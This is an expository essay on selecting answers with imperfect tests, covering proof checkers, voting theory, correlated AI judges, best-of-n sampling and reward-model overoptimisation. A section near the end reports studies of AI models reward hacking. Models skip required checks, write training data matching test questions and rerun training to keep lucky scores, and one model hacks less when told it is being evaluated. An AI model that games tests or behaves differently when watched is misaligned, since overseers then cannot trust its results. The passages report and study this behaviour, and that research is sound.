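Samuel had to supply a list of terms and fix the value of a piece, but DeepMind's program AlphaZero needed neither. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play*, gave it the rules of each game and a neural network with random initial settings. The network took in a position and produced a list of promising moves and an estimate of the result. The program played against itself, using a search guided by these outputs to choose each move. After each game, training adjusted the network so that its estimates came closer to the actual result (plus one for a win, zero for a draw and minus one for a loss) and its list of promising moves came closer to the moves the search had preferred.

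AlphaZero learned to evaluate chess positions by playing about 44 million games against itself. Its designers did not give it any piece values, such as a queen being worth more than a pawn. After four hours of training on thousands of specialised processors, it was already outperforming Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, the fully trained version won 155 games, lost six and drew the rest, a level of play none of its designers could have matched.

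AlphaZero also came closer than Samuel's program to meeting Ashby's condition that the machine should win by judgment. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined about 60 million, so its advantage cannot have come from looking at more positions. Chance had the limited role that Bigelow and Wiesner would have allowed it. During training, the designers added random noise to the choice of moves so that the program would try some it would otherwise not have tried, and the results showed whether those moves were good.

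The designers still chose the final criterion. If they had scored a loss as plus one and a win as minus one, the same procedure would have trained an expert at losing. They also chose to score a draw as zero. A player who needs a win in the last round of a tournament gains nothing from a draw, and a program trained to treat draws as losses would learn to take more risks. AlphaZero could never have discovered that a draw should count for less, no matter how many games it played.

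### When the final criterion is a proof checker

In mathematics, a proof checker can take the place of the won game. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms by the rules of logic. A person or machine searching for a proof needs intermediate criteria, such as a sense of which unfinished arguments look promising, and can improve them based on whether the checker accepts the finished proof. The checker needs no information about how the proof was found, and it doesn't have to be able to find one itself.

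In January 2026 two AI systems, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's Aristotle, solved a problem about factorials that the mathematician Paul Erdős and three colleagues had published without a solution in 1975. The proof checker Lean accepted the proof. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) translates it into ordinary mathematical prose.

They could do so only after people had corrected the question. The factorial of a whole number, written with an exclamation mark, is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 up to it, so 4! is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24. The question is, roughly, whether there are infinitely many whole numbers a, b and n for which a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)! exactly and a + b exceeds n by more than a chosen multiple of the logarithm of n.

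The original wording, read literally, has a correct but worthless answer. If a equals n, both products become n! × b!, so the first always divides the second, however large b is. Mathematicians who discussed the problem online concluded that Erdős and his colleagues could not have meant this. They added the condition that a and b must each be less than n by at least a fixed proportion of n, which rules out the easy answer and leaves a real problem to solve.

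Lean would have accepted a proof of either version, because it checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement it receives, but not whether that statement expresses the question somebody wanted to ask. People had to decide which version was intended, and then read the formal statement to confirm that it matched.

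## How accurate does the test have to be?

A proof checker like Lean almost never accepts a bad candidate, but most tests pass some bad candidates and reject some good ones. How much these errors matter depends on how rare good candidates are.

### Rare answers and false passes

Suppose a fraction p of the candidates is good. The test passes good candidates at a rate s and bad ones at a rate f, and it makes its mistakes at random. The share of accepted candidates that are good is then:

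ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

A test that passes 90 per cent of good candidates and only 5 per cent of bad ones can still accept mostly bad ones. If one candidate in 100 is good, a batch of 10,000 contains 100 good candidates, of which 90 pass, and 9,900 bad ones, of which 495 pass. Only about 15 per cent of the accepted candidates are good. If one candidate in 1,000 is good, the share drops below 2 per cent.

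The test multiplies the odds that a candidate is good by s/f, which is 18 here. To make 90 per cent of the accepted candidates good when only one in 100 is good to begin with, the ratio has to be 891. A test that passes 90 per cent of good candidates could then pass only about one bad candidate in 1,000. As a rough rule, f must be well below p. Raising s helps much less than lowering f, because even a perfect s of 1 would lift the ratio only from 18 to 20.

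The crossword loop described earlier has one right answer among nearly twelve million strings. If its checks passed one wrong string in a million, about twelve wrong strings would pass along with the right one.

Drawing more candidates doesn't change the share of passing candidates that are good, because it adds good and bad ones in the same proportion. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) applies this to an AI system that generates many answers and submits a random one that passes. Its chance of success is the chance that anything passes, multiplied by that share. With the same test and one good candidate in 100, a single candidate gives a 0.9 per cent chance of submitting a good answer. Ten candidates give about 7 per cent and a hundred about 15 per cent, after which more candidates add almost nothing.

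Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had already warned of this limit in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, for programs that an AI model rewrites until they pass a set of tests. They treat proof checkers as the exception. If f is zero, every accepted candidate is good however small p is, and rejecting a good one only makes another attempt necessary.

Someone running a search usually doesn't know p, but a long series of failures suggests that p is low. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), which is about training models on mathematics, finds that an answer is more likely to be a false pass if the test rejected many attempts before it.

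The rate f for a given test also depends on which model wrote the programs. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, and used a much more thorough set of tests to identify the correct programs. Among wrong programs, 1.5 per cent of those by Vicuna-7B, a small early model, passed the basic tests, compared with 31 per cent of those by the far stronger GPT-4o. Yet Stroebl and colleagues found that a passing program is more likely to be wrong if a weak model wrote it. Both results are consistent with the formula, because a weak model writes so few correct programs that its low p outweighs its low f.

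### Repeating a weak test

Testing the same candidate again can help when drawing more candidates cannot. Suppose each vote on a yes-or-no question is right 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others. A majority of three votes is then right 65 per cent of the time, a majority of 11 is right 75 per cent, and a majority of 101 is right about 98 per cent, because on average 61 of the 101 votes are right and the number rarely falls as low as 50. The Condorcet jury theorem, published in 1785, describes this effect. If each vote is right only 40 per cent of the time, the theorem also implies that adding votes makes the majority less reliable, and a majority of 101 is right only about 2 per cent of the time.

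A selector can make up for a weak test by running many independent tests on each candidate and accepting those that pass a majority. Suppose one candidate in 100 is good, and each test passes 60 per cent of good candidates and 40 per cent of bad ones. After one test, 1.5 per cent of the accepted candidates are good. With 101 tests per candidate, about a third are good, and it takes about 230 tests to reach 90 per cent.

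These figures assume that someone counts the votes without error. The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, dropped that assumption. His lectures appeared in print in *Automata Studies*, the same 1956 volume as Ashby's chapter. Every part of his machine fails with probability ε, including the parts that count votes. He builds the machine in triplicate and sends the three results to a "majority organ", which passes on whatever at least two of them agree on. If each copy errs with probability η, the new probability of error is:

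η* = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

The last bracket is the chance that at least two of the three copies are wrong. Suppose the parts fail 1 per cent of the time and the original machine errs 10 per cent of the time. Tripling the machine cuts the error to 3.7 per cent, and tripling the result cuts it to 1.4 per cent. Further rounds bring it close to 1 per cent but never below, because the last majority organ itself fails that often. If the parts fail one time in six or more, repeated tripling makes the output no better than a coin toss. Parts that work 60 per cent of the time can therefore be used as voters only if something reliable counts the votes.

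Von Neumann got the error below the floor by replacing each wire with a bundle of wires. The machine reads a signal as "yes" if nearly all the wires are active and as "no" if nearly none are. If the parts are reliable enough, a large enough bundle can make the final error as small as the designer likes. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch recalls in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with the result because it required better neurons than he could expect in a real brain.

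Boosting, which Robert Schapire introduced in 1990 and developed with Yoav Freund, combines weak rules without relying on their errors being independent. In the best-known version, a computer looks for a simple rule that does slightly better than chance on a set of labelled examples, such as emails that people have marked as spam or not spam. It then gives more weight to the emails the rule got wrong, looks for another rule that does better than chance on the reweighted set, and repeats. The final classifier is a weighted vote of all the rules. Because the computer chooses each new rule with more weight on earlier mistakes, the rules do not all fail on the same examples. But boosting can make a strong test out of weak ones only when a more reliable test has already labelled the examples.

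### When the voters make the same mistakes

Von Neumann assumed that parts fail independently, though he called dependent failures "a good deal more realistic". When judges tend to make the same errors, adding votes reduces those errors only to a limit. If one bad candidate in 20 is plausible enough to get past most judges, the majority will pass those candidates however many judges vote, so f cannot fall below 5 per cent. If one candidate in 100 is good, at most about 17 per cent of the accepted candidates will then be good, even if the panel never rejects a good one.

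Developers often use language models as judges of other models' answers, and they often poll several in the hope that their mistakes will cancel out. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven model families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth using a formula from survey statistics:

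n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. As k grows, the formula approaches 1/φ, so even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

The panel was right on 72.0 per cent of the questions, while a simulation of independent judges with the same individual error rates gave about 94 per cent. Better ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11 per cent of that gap. The best single judge scored 71.8 per cent, and on two other sets of questions the best judge beat the panel. Kohli chose many questions on which the human annotators disagreed, so some of the judges' shared errors may be defensible readings. But the panel was also worth only about two independent votes when it had to pick the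 better of two chatbot answers.

Better judges do not make more independent errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average error correlation of 0.56 between GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, all from different companies. Together, the three were worth about 1.4 independent votes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors, as do models from the same developer. Among the leading models, however, Hossain and colleagues found that judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same one.

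However, the number of effective votes doesn't measure how good a panel is. On the same 400 pairs of answers, the three leading models reached 93.3 per cent accuracy by majority vote. Ten weaker judges, worth nearly four independent votes, reached only 60.3 per cent.

Whether extra votes help depends on how they change the ratio s/f. Iyengar drew votes at random from eight AI judges and compared single votes with majorities of nine. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, using majorities raised the share of correct answers passed from 93.1 to 95.5 per cent, but it also raised the share of wrong answers passed from 50.7 to 53.4 per cent. The ratio fell slightly, from 1.84 to 1.79, so the extra votes did not help. At least six of the eight judges had passed a third of the wrong answers. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the majority passed a quarter fewer wrong answers and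 slightly more correct ones, and the system's success rate rose by up to 4.8 percentage points.

Polling models for answers has the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the votes did not show which one.

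### Searching by halves

A test that answers a more useful question may speed up a search far more than extra votes can. Ashby imagines looking for one particular atom in the visible universe, which he estimates to contain about 10⁷³ atoms. A machine that checked a million atoms a second would take more than 10⁵⁷ centuries to check them all. But a selector that can identify which half of the universe contains the atom, then which half of that half, and so on, needs only log₂ 10⁷³, or about 243, answers. At one answer a second, the search takes just over four minutes.

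Each of these answers supplies a full bit of information, whereas checking a single atom supplies almost none, as with another loss by a bad chess player.

For halving to work, the test must show whether the target is in a group without first finding it. Ashby takes this condition from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. There must also be a practical way to form the groups. Ashby's example is a machine with 50 inputs that can each take 25 values, giving about 10⁷⁰ possible settings. If each input controls a separate part, and someone can see whether that part is working, they can set the inputs one at a time in at most 1,250 trials. They cannot do this if every part affects every other. Ashby thinks separable systems are so common on earth that people take them for granted.

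A test that recognises a finished answer may not help to halve the remaining possibilities. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding a setting of a circuit's many on/off inputs that turns its output on. Anyone can check a complete setting by running the circuit. To halve the possibilities, a test would have to determine whether any solution has the first input off. This question is NP-complete, so no known method answers it quickly for every circuit.

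Halving is also sensitive to errors, because one wrong answer sends the rest of the search into the wrong half. If each of Ashby's 243 answers were right 99 per cent of the time, the search would find the atom only about 9 per cent of the time. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer would raise this to 93 per cent if the errors were independent, and the search would still take only about twelve minutes.

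### Eight attempts at a software fix

Sunkaraneni and colleagues also measured how much an imperfect selector can gain from repeated attempts. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, each with hidden tests that decide whether a fix works. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, made eight independent attempts at each problem. The same model then chose among the fixes without seeing the hidden tests. It first acted as a critic, judging each fix separately and discarding those that got no support. Then it acted as a comparator, comparing the remaining fixes in pairs and choosing the one with the most wins. It saw each pair in both orders, and a win counted only if both orders gave the same result.

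A single attempt solved 67.0 per cent of the problems. At least one of eight attempts worked on 79.0 per cent, so perfect selection would have solved that many. The learned selector solved 76.4 per cent, which is 78 per cent of the possible gain over a single attempt. Of the 118 problems it failed to solve, 105 had no working fix among the eight attempts, so better selection could have solved only 13 more. With 16 attempts, perfect selection would still have solved only 79.2 per cent.

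About 68 per cent of all the attempts the selector chose from worked, whereas only one candidate in 100 was good in the example at the start of this section.

The paper also proves that a weak preference can be enough. Suppose k candidates include at least one good one, and each comparison between a good and a bad candidate favours the good one with probability at least ½ + σ. If r independent comparisons decide each pair, the chance of ending up with a bad candidate is at most:

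k² e^(−2rσ²)

With eight candidates and comparisons that are right 60 per cent of the time, about 440 votes on each pair would bring this chance below 1 per cent. In the experiment, though, extra votes soon stopped helping. With comparisons alone, the share of problems solved was 75.5 per cent with one vote per pair, 76.2 per cent with three and 75.9 per cent with fifteen. This is consistent with repeated votes by the same model sharing errors.

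Selection fails completely if none of the candidates is good, but it can also fail when nearly all of them are. The paper describes a set of options of which exactly one is bad, with nothing to show which. A selector has no basis for preferring one option to another, however many samples it draws.

More often the selector has some information, but too little. When the model Qwen3.6-27B compared its own fixes without seeing the rest of the software, its comparisons were barely better than chance (σ = 0.04), and selection solved 67.0 per cent of the problems. With access to the software, σ rose to 0.09, and selection from the same fixes solved 69.6 per cent. For fixes by another model, Gemma-4-31B, the learned selector solved 61.0 per cent, while choosing the shortest fix solved 62.8 per cent.

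A learned selector wastes effort where a reliable test already exists. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks, an ordinary program can check whether a plan works. Picking plans with this checker solved 99.0 per cent of the puzzles, the same as the learned selector. It used less than a sixth of the computation, measured by the amount of text the models processed.

Selection can also make results worse. On CommonGen, where the model must write a sentence that includes certain required concepts, its first attempt succeeded 80.5 per cent of the time, but the full selector lowered this to 73.0 per cent. Using the critics alone barely changed the result, so the drop came from the comparisons, which favoured something other than including every concept. Repeating a comparison that usually picks the worse answer makes the wrong choice more likely, just as a larger jury does worse when each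 juror is right less than half the time.

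## What happens when a flawed criterion is applied to more candidates?

When candidates either pass or fail a test, drawing more of them doesn't change the share of good ones among those that pass. Many selectors instead score every candidate and keep the one with the highest score. The winner is then the candidate with the highest sum of quality and scoring error, so a larger pool creates more chances for a candidate to win because of a large error.

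Such a score is a proxy, a measurable criterion that stands in for what somebody wants. An employer wants able staff, for example, but sees only applicants' test marks. Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart made the point about British monetary policy in 1975, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it this wording in 1997. How badly a proxy fails depends on where its errors come from.

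### Chance error

Suppose 1,000 job applicants take a test. Each person's score is the sum of their ability and their luck on the day. Ability and luck are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

Suppose an employer hires the top scorer among 1,000 applicants, and each score is the sum of ability and luck, which are independent and each follow a standard normal distribution. The largest of 1,000 draws from that distribution averages 3.24, so that would be the hire's average ability if the employer could see ability directly. Scores spread √2 times as widely as ability, so the top score averages about 4.6. On average, half of that score is luck, so the hire's ability averages about 2.3.

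Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. If value V and error X are independent, normal and average zero, a candidate with score u has an expected value of:

E[V | score = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If luck had three times the standard deviation of ability, ability would make up only a tenth of each score, on average. The highest scorer among 1,000 candidates would then have a score above 10 but an ability of only about 1.

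Adding candidates still helps when the criterion is flawed. If luck and ability contribute equally to scores, the winner among ten applicants averages 2.2 in score and 1.1 in ability, and the winner among a million averages 6.9 and 3.4. An employer who takes the scores at face value will be more disappointed by the winner from the larger pool, even though that winner is, on average, more able.

### Errors with heavy tails

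The effect of applying a flawed criterion to more candidates depends on how quickly large errors become rare. If ability and error are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, the likelihood of a combination falls as the sum of their squares rises. A score of 10 is therefore much more likely to come from an ability of 5 and an error of 5 (a sum of 50) than from an ability of 0 and an error of 10 (a sum of 100), so high scorers have both high ability and large errors in their favor.

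Suppose the marking software occasionally adds a large number to someone's score, and sometimes an enormous one. These errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of larger errors falls more slowly than any exponential curve. A very high score then most likely comes from one huge error added to ordinary ability.

The table compares the two cases. Ability is standard normal in both. The heavy-tailed error follows a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is bell-shaped but produces extreme values far more often than a normal distribution does.

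| Score | Expected ability, normal error | Expected ability, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 |

If the error were normal, fewer than one applicant in a trillion would score above 10. With the heavy-tailed error, the best of 1,000 applicants typically scores about 12 and has an expected ability of about 0.3. The best of a million typically scores about 117 but has an expected ability of about 0.03, which is little better than hiring at random.

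Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error is independent of value and has a sufficiently heavier tail than value does, raising the score needed for selection eventually brings the expected value of the selected candidates back to the pool's average. If the error's tail is thin enough and value has no upper limit, the expected value instead grows without bound.

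How the error's tail compares with the goal's matters more than the error's tail alone. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a benign case in which the goal has the heavier tail and selection remains useful. If a few applicants were hundreds of times as productive as the rest, for example, an enormous score might well belong to one of them.

### Errors that depend on the candidate

Real errors often depend on the candidate's quality, and then selection can fail even if the errors have thin tails. Kwa and colleagues imagine a test that measures very good and very bad candidates perfectly but makes normally distributed errors, with a standard deviation of 2, for everyone whose ability is between −1 and 1. Among those who score above 5, candidates from this middle range outnumber those whose ability is actually above 5 by more than 10,000 to one. However high the passing score is, the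 expected ability of those who pass will not rise above 1.

In other cases, harder selection leaves the selector worse off than no selection. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs, here called A, B and C:

| Output | How often the model produces it | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
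| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy ranks A and B correctly, and they make up 98 per cent of what the model produces, so the proxy would look reliable in a casual check. A single output has an average quality of 0.74. Picking the highest-scoring of four outputs raises this to 0.84, because A usually beats B and C seldom appears. With 20 outputs, C wins a third of the time and average quality is 0.73, slightly worse than with no selection. With 100, C wins 87 per cent of the time and average quality falls to 0.47.

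Gao and colleagues use a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant to discuss several ways in which a proxy can diverge from a goal. For instance, longer answers may be better over the range that people have judged, and a proxy trained on those judgments will still give longer answers higher scores far outside that range. Or length and quality may both result from how much the writer knows, so that padding an answer raises its score without improving it. A capable enough system might also manipulate the proxy deliberately.

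### Measuring how hard a selector selects

When a model generates n answers and a proxy picks the highest-scoring one, AI developers call the procedure best-of-n sampling. They measure the strength of the selection by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is a measure of how far the distribution of selected answers has moved from the model's ordinary distribution. To calculate it, they take the logarithm of how many times more likely selection has made each answer, then average over the selected answers. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

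For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is at most:

ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula comes from ranking all possible answers by proxy score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single answer is equally likely to have any rank v, while the best of n has rank v with density nvⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the best-of-n answers gives ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Choosing the best of 1,000 answers produces a distribution that diverges from the original distribution of answers by 5.9 nats, or 8.5 bits. Ashby's method counts picking one of 1,000 as about ten bits of selection. The divergence is smaller because the best of 1,000 answers falls outside the top thousandth of all possible answers about 37 per cent of the time.

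The formula gives only an upper limit because a model may produce the same answer more than once. If it can produce only two answers and they are equally likely, even choosing the best of a million samples cannot move the distribution by more than ln 2, or 0.69 nats. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) derives tighter limits for such models.

### The rise and fall of true reward

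Many chatbots learn from a reward model, a proxy for human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, the reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and developers train the chatbot to score highly on it. In 2022 Gao and colleagues measured what happens as this selection gets stronger. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's comparisons of answers. They then used the proxies to select answers and scored those answers with the gold model.

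The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these formulas fitted the gold score:

- best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α sets the initial gain and β sets how strongly the gain later reverses. Both depend on the proxy and the method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak comes at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. The gain would return to zero at 25 nats, but reaching that point with best-of-n sampling would take hundreds of billions of answers. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself and can move much further.

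Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then found that it also fit results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data led to higher gold scores and a smaller decline. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance.

Independent, normally distributed error cannot explain the fall, because with such error true value always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any the proxy was trained on.

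These older experiments used relatives of GPT-3, but later work has extended the main result. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a chatbot directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. It measured true quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the results.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in open reward models and found mostly thin ones. When the reward model Starling 7B-alpha scored 16,000 answers from a Llama chatbot, the scores were roughly normal. They therefore suggest that the fall Gao and colleagues observed came from errors that depend on quality, though they could not rule out rare extremes their search had missed.

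Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added what the earlier formulas lacked, a rule for how the gain depends on the amount of preference data. They proved, for a simplified model with normally distributed quality, that the gain in true reward is at most:

σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality among the answers, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the chance that a given answer suits a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further selection cannot raise this limit. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million roughly doubles the logarithm, which raises the attainable gain by only about 41 per cent.

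Aouad and colleagues then repeated the earlier experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of up to 4 billion parameters, and up to 8,192 answers to each prompt. The best gold score reached by selection grew with the number of comparisons much as the theory predicts.

Larger or newer reward models still have systematic faults. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one altered to exploit a likely weakness. On average, the models scored the good answer higher in 68 to 84 per cent of pairs. When the alteration removed an answer's hedges, one model scored the good answer higher only 21 per cent of the time. Using that model to choose from more candidates would favour answers with unjustified confidence.

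### Passing the test and missing its purpose

A model is reward hacking when it raises its score by exploiting weaknesses in the scoring instead of doing the intended task. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks in data processing and programming. Each task could be solved honestly but also offered shortcuts, such as skipping a required check. The rate at which models took shortcuts ranged from 0 per cent of runs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

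DeepSeek-V3, which has the same underlying model as R1-Zero but had much less reinforcement learning, took shortcuts in only 0.6 per cent of runs. One would expect this if training that selects for high scores also selects for shortcuts. But the two models' later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

The newest model Thaman tested was Claude Opus 4.5, which is well behind the current frontier. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a November 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives a tentative result for a different model. In one environment built to tempt models into taking a shortcut, Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34 per cent of runs. When the instructions began with a line explaining that the environment measured agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line lowered the older Fable 5.1's rate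 only from 57 to 53 per cent. Tests that a model recognises may therefore understate how often it takes shortcuts elsewhere.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against pooling these percentages, and *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that how often a model hacks in one setting does not predict how often it will in another. It is also unclear whether more capable models hack more often. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that every model it tested tried to cheat in some of its cybersecurity tests, with no clear trend by capability. Rogero's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) also finds the wider evidence mixed, but concludes that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways.

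Agents can exploit chance as well as systematic flaws. In *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), agents had to improve a model's performance on a test. Most of the hacking by GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 involved writing training examples to match the test's questions. The GPT models hacked much less often, and in three of their four cases they repeated the same training with different random starting points and kept the best score. As with the employer's lucky applicants, the best score partly reflects chance, but here the agent reporting the score also selected it. No agent hacked on AIME 2025, a set of mathematics problems.

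### Stopping earlier

If true reward rises and then falls, the simplest remedy is to stop near the peak. In the example with outputs A, B and C, that means choosing from four outputs instead of 100. In reinforcement learning, developers often try to do something similar by penalising KL divergence from the original model. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty worked like early stopping. It kept the model closer to the original but did not increase the true reward at a given divergence. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

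Gao and colleagues could find the peak because they had the gold model. A developer who wants to stop there needs fresh human judgments or a rule instead. Aouad and colleagues supply a rule that lets the divergence grow only as fast as the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

Limiting divergence does not protect against heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with such errors, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average score while staying almost identical to the original and becoming no more useful. If one answer in a million has a score ten million points too high, the average rises by ten points. Best-of-n sampling limits this effect because it makes any particular answer at most n times as likely. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that best-of-n avoids the severe form of the problem for a broad class of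 reward distributions. The winner's value can still fall back to average, as it did for the employer with faulty marking software.

### Combining criteria

Combining several proxies reduces chance error. If each applicant takes four tests with independent luck and the employer averages the scores, the ability of the top scorer among 1,000 rises from 2.3 to 2.9. Averaging does not cancel errors that the tests share, just as a panel of similar judges gains little from extra votes. A selector can also rank candidates by their lowest score, so that a weak candidate wins only if every proxy overrates it.

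Aouad and colleagues cite experiments in which ensembles of reward models and pessimistic scoring reduced overoptimisation. In one of these, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

A second criterion can also be kept out of the selection and used only to check the result. *SpecBench* (2026) gives coding agents one set of tests to work with and hides another, then measures reward hacking by the gap between the two pass rates. The hidden tests can expose a program that merely fits the visible ones, but only as long as nobody uses them to select programs.

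### Updating the criterion

Developers can also collect new judgments as the model changes and retrain the proxy on the answers the model now gives. Gao and colleagues used their formula to calculate the benefit. Splitting a distance d into k equal rounds, with a new proxy for each, gives:

R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

The extra gain is βd ln k. It comes entirely from reducing the later decline, so the part of the loss due to chance error remains. This result is calculated, not measured, and it assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and the distances can be added together.

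There is direct evidence that repairing a test helps. Thaman removed opportunities for shortcuts from the tasks, and the rate at which models took them fell by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 88 per cent, without lowering the models' success rate. The repair covered weaknesses that Thaman already knew about. Rogero reports that agents often look for another way to cheat when developers close the first, so one round of repairs may not be enough.

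New judgments help only if the people giving them can see the fault. In an earlier experiment that Gao and colleagues mention, people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by judging its attempts. The hand learned to hover in front of the ball, where it only appeared to be grasping it. More judgments from the same viewpoint would have rewarded the same behavior, but a side view would have revealed the fault.

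## Where does the criterion come from?

From a side view, the robot hand's trainers would have seen that it was not holding the ball, because they already knew what holding a ball means. People can correct a proxy only by comparing it with another standard, and that standard must have come from somewhere too. Ashby ran into a similar regress in the *Introduction* when he asked how anyone originally gets a regulator.

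### A regulator made by another regulator

Anyone who makes a machine with particular properties must select the right parts and design from many wrong ones, and so acts as a regulator. If the machine is also a regulator, one regulator has made another. For example, an engineer makes a thermostat, parents and teachers shaped the engineer, and the chain seems to go back forever. Ashby asks whether this regress is a *reductio ad absurdum* of his whole position, and says he thinks it is not.

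The chain begins with natural selection, which has favoured regulators throughout the earth's history (two thousand million years according to the *Introduction*, less than half the modern figure). So the first regulators were survivors that nobody had made. Some of the survivors have the goal of making regulators, which Ashby thinks needs no further explanation. In his view, a scientist would be only "mildly curious" about why something happens in two stages when it could happen in one.

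He adds in passing that the second regulator's goal differs from the first's. The engineer wants a thermostat that works, while the thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees. A criterion can therefore change as it passes down the chain.

Ashby also considers whether the method is circular in practice, since people seem to need a solution to the problem of getting a regulator before they can start on it. He imagines sociologists who must design a regulator for the social and economic world with only human capacities. His answer is amplification by stages, because the regulator they build may have more capacity than they do. Even with that extra capacity, the sociologists would still have to decide what kind of economy to aim for.

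Natural selection ends the regress of regulators because it needs no regulator itself. In *Principles of the self-organizing system*, Ashby (1962) found an even simpler case of selection without a selector. He points out, in a passage quoted by the Principia Cybernetica Web, that a system has far more states that it will leave than states in which it will stay. When the system settles, one of those few stable states has been selected. For example, a marble dropped anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom without anyone choosing that position.

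Ashby thought that every isolated machine with fixed laws settles like this. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in the online notebook *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972*, calls this an overstatement, because some chaotic systems without friction wander through nearly all their states and never settle. Such selection also amounts to little, because the marble's resting place is neither appropriate nor inappropriate until somebody wants the marble in a particular place.

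### The limits in the homeostat

The homeostat's builder set its criterion. The machine had four units, each with a pivoted magnet whose position depended on currents from all four. Ashby called each magnet's deviation from its central position an essential variable. In an animal, an essential variable is a quantity, such as body temperature, that must stay within limits for the animal to survive.

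When a magnet strayed past its limit, a switch in its unit stepped to the next of 25 positions. Each position set how the unit responded to the other units, using values Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. If the magnets then settled near the centre, the switches stayed where they were. The four switches had 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations, or about 18.6 bits of variety. Ashby could reverse a connection while the machine was running, and the machine would step through new combinations until it reached a stable one.

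Ashby decided that the position of the magnets mattered, and how far they could turn before the switches changed the connections. Nothing in the homeostat could change those limits. He did not choose the combination of connections it kept, and usually could not have predicted it, but with narrower limits the machine would have rejected some of the combinations it kept.

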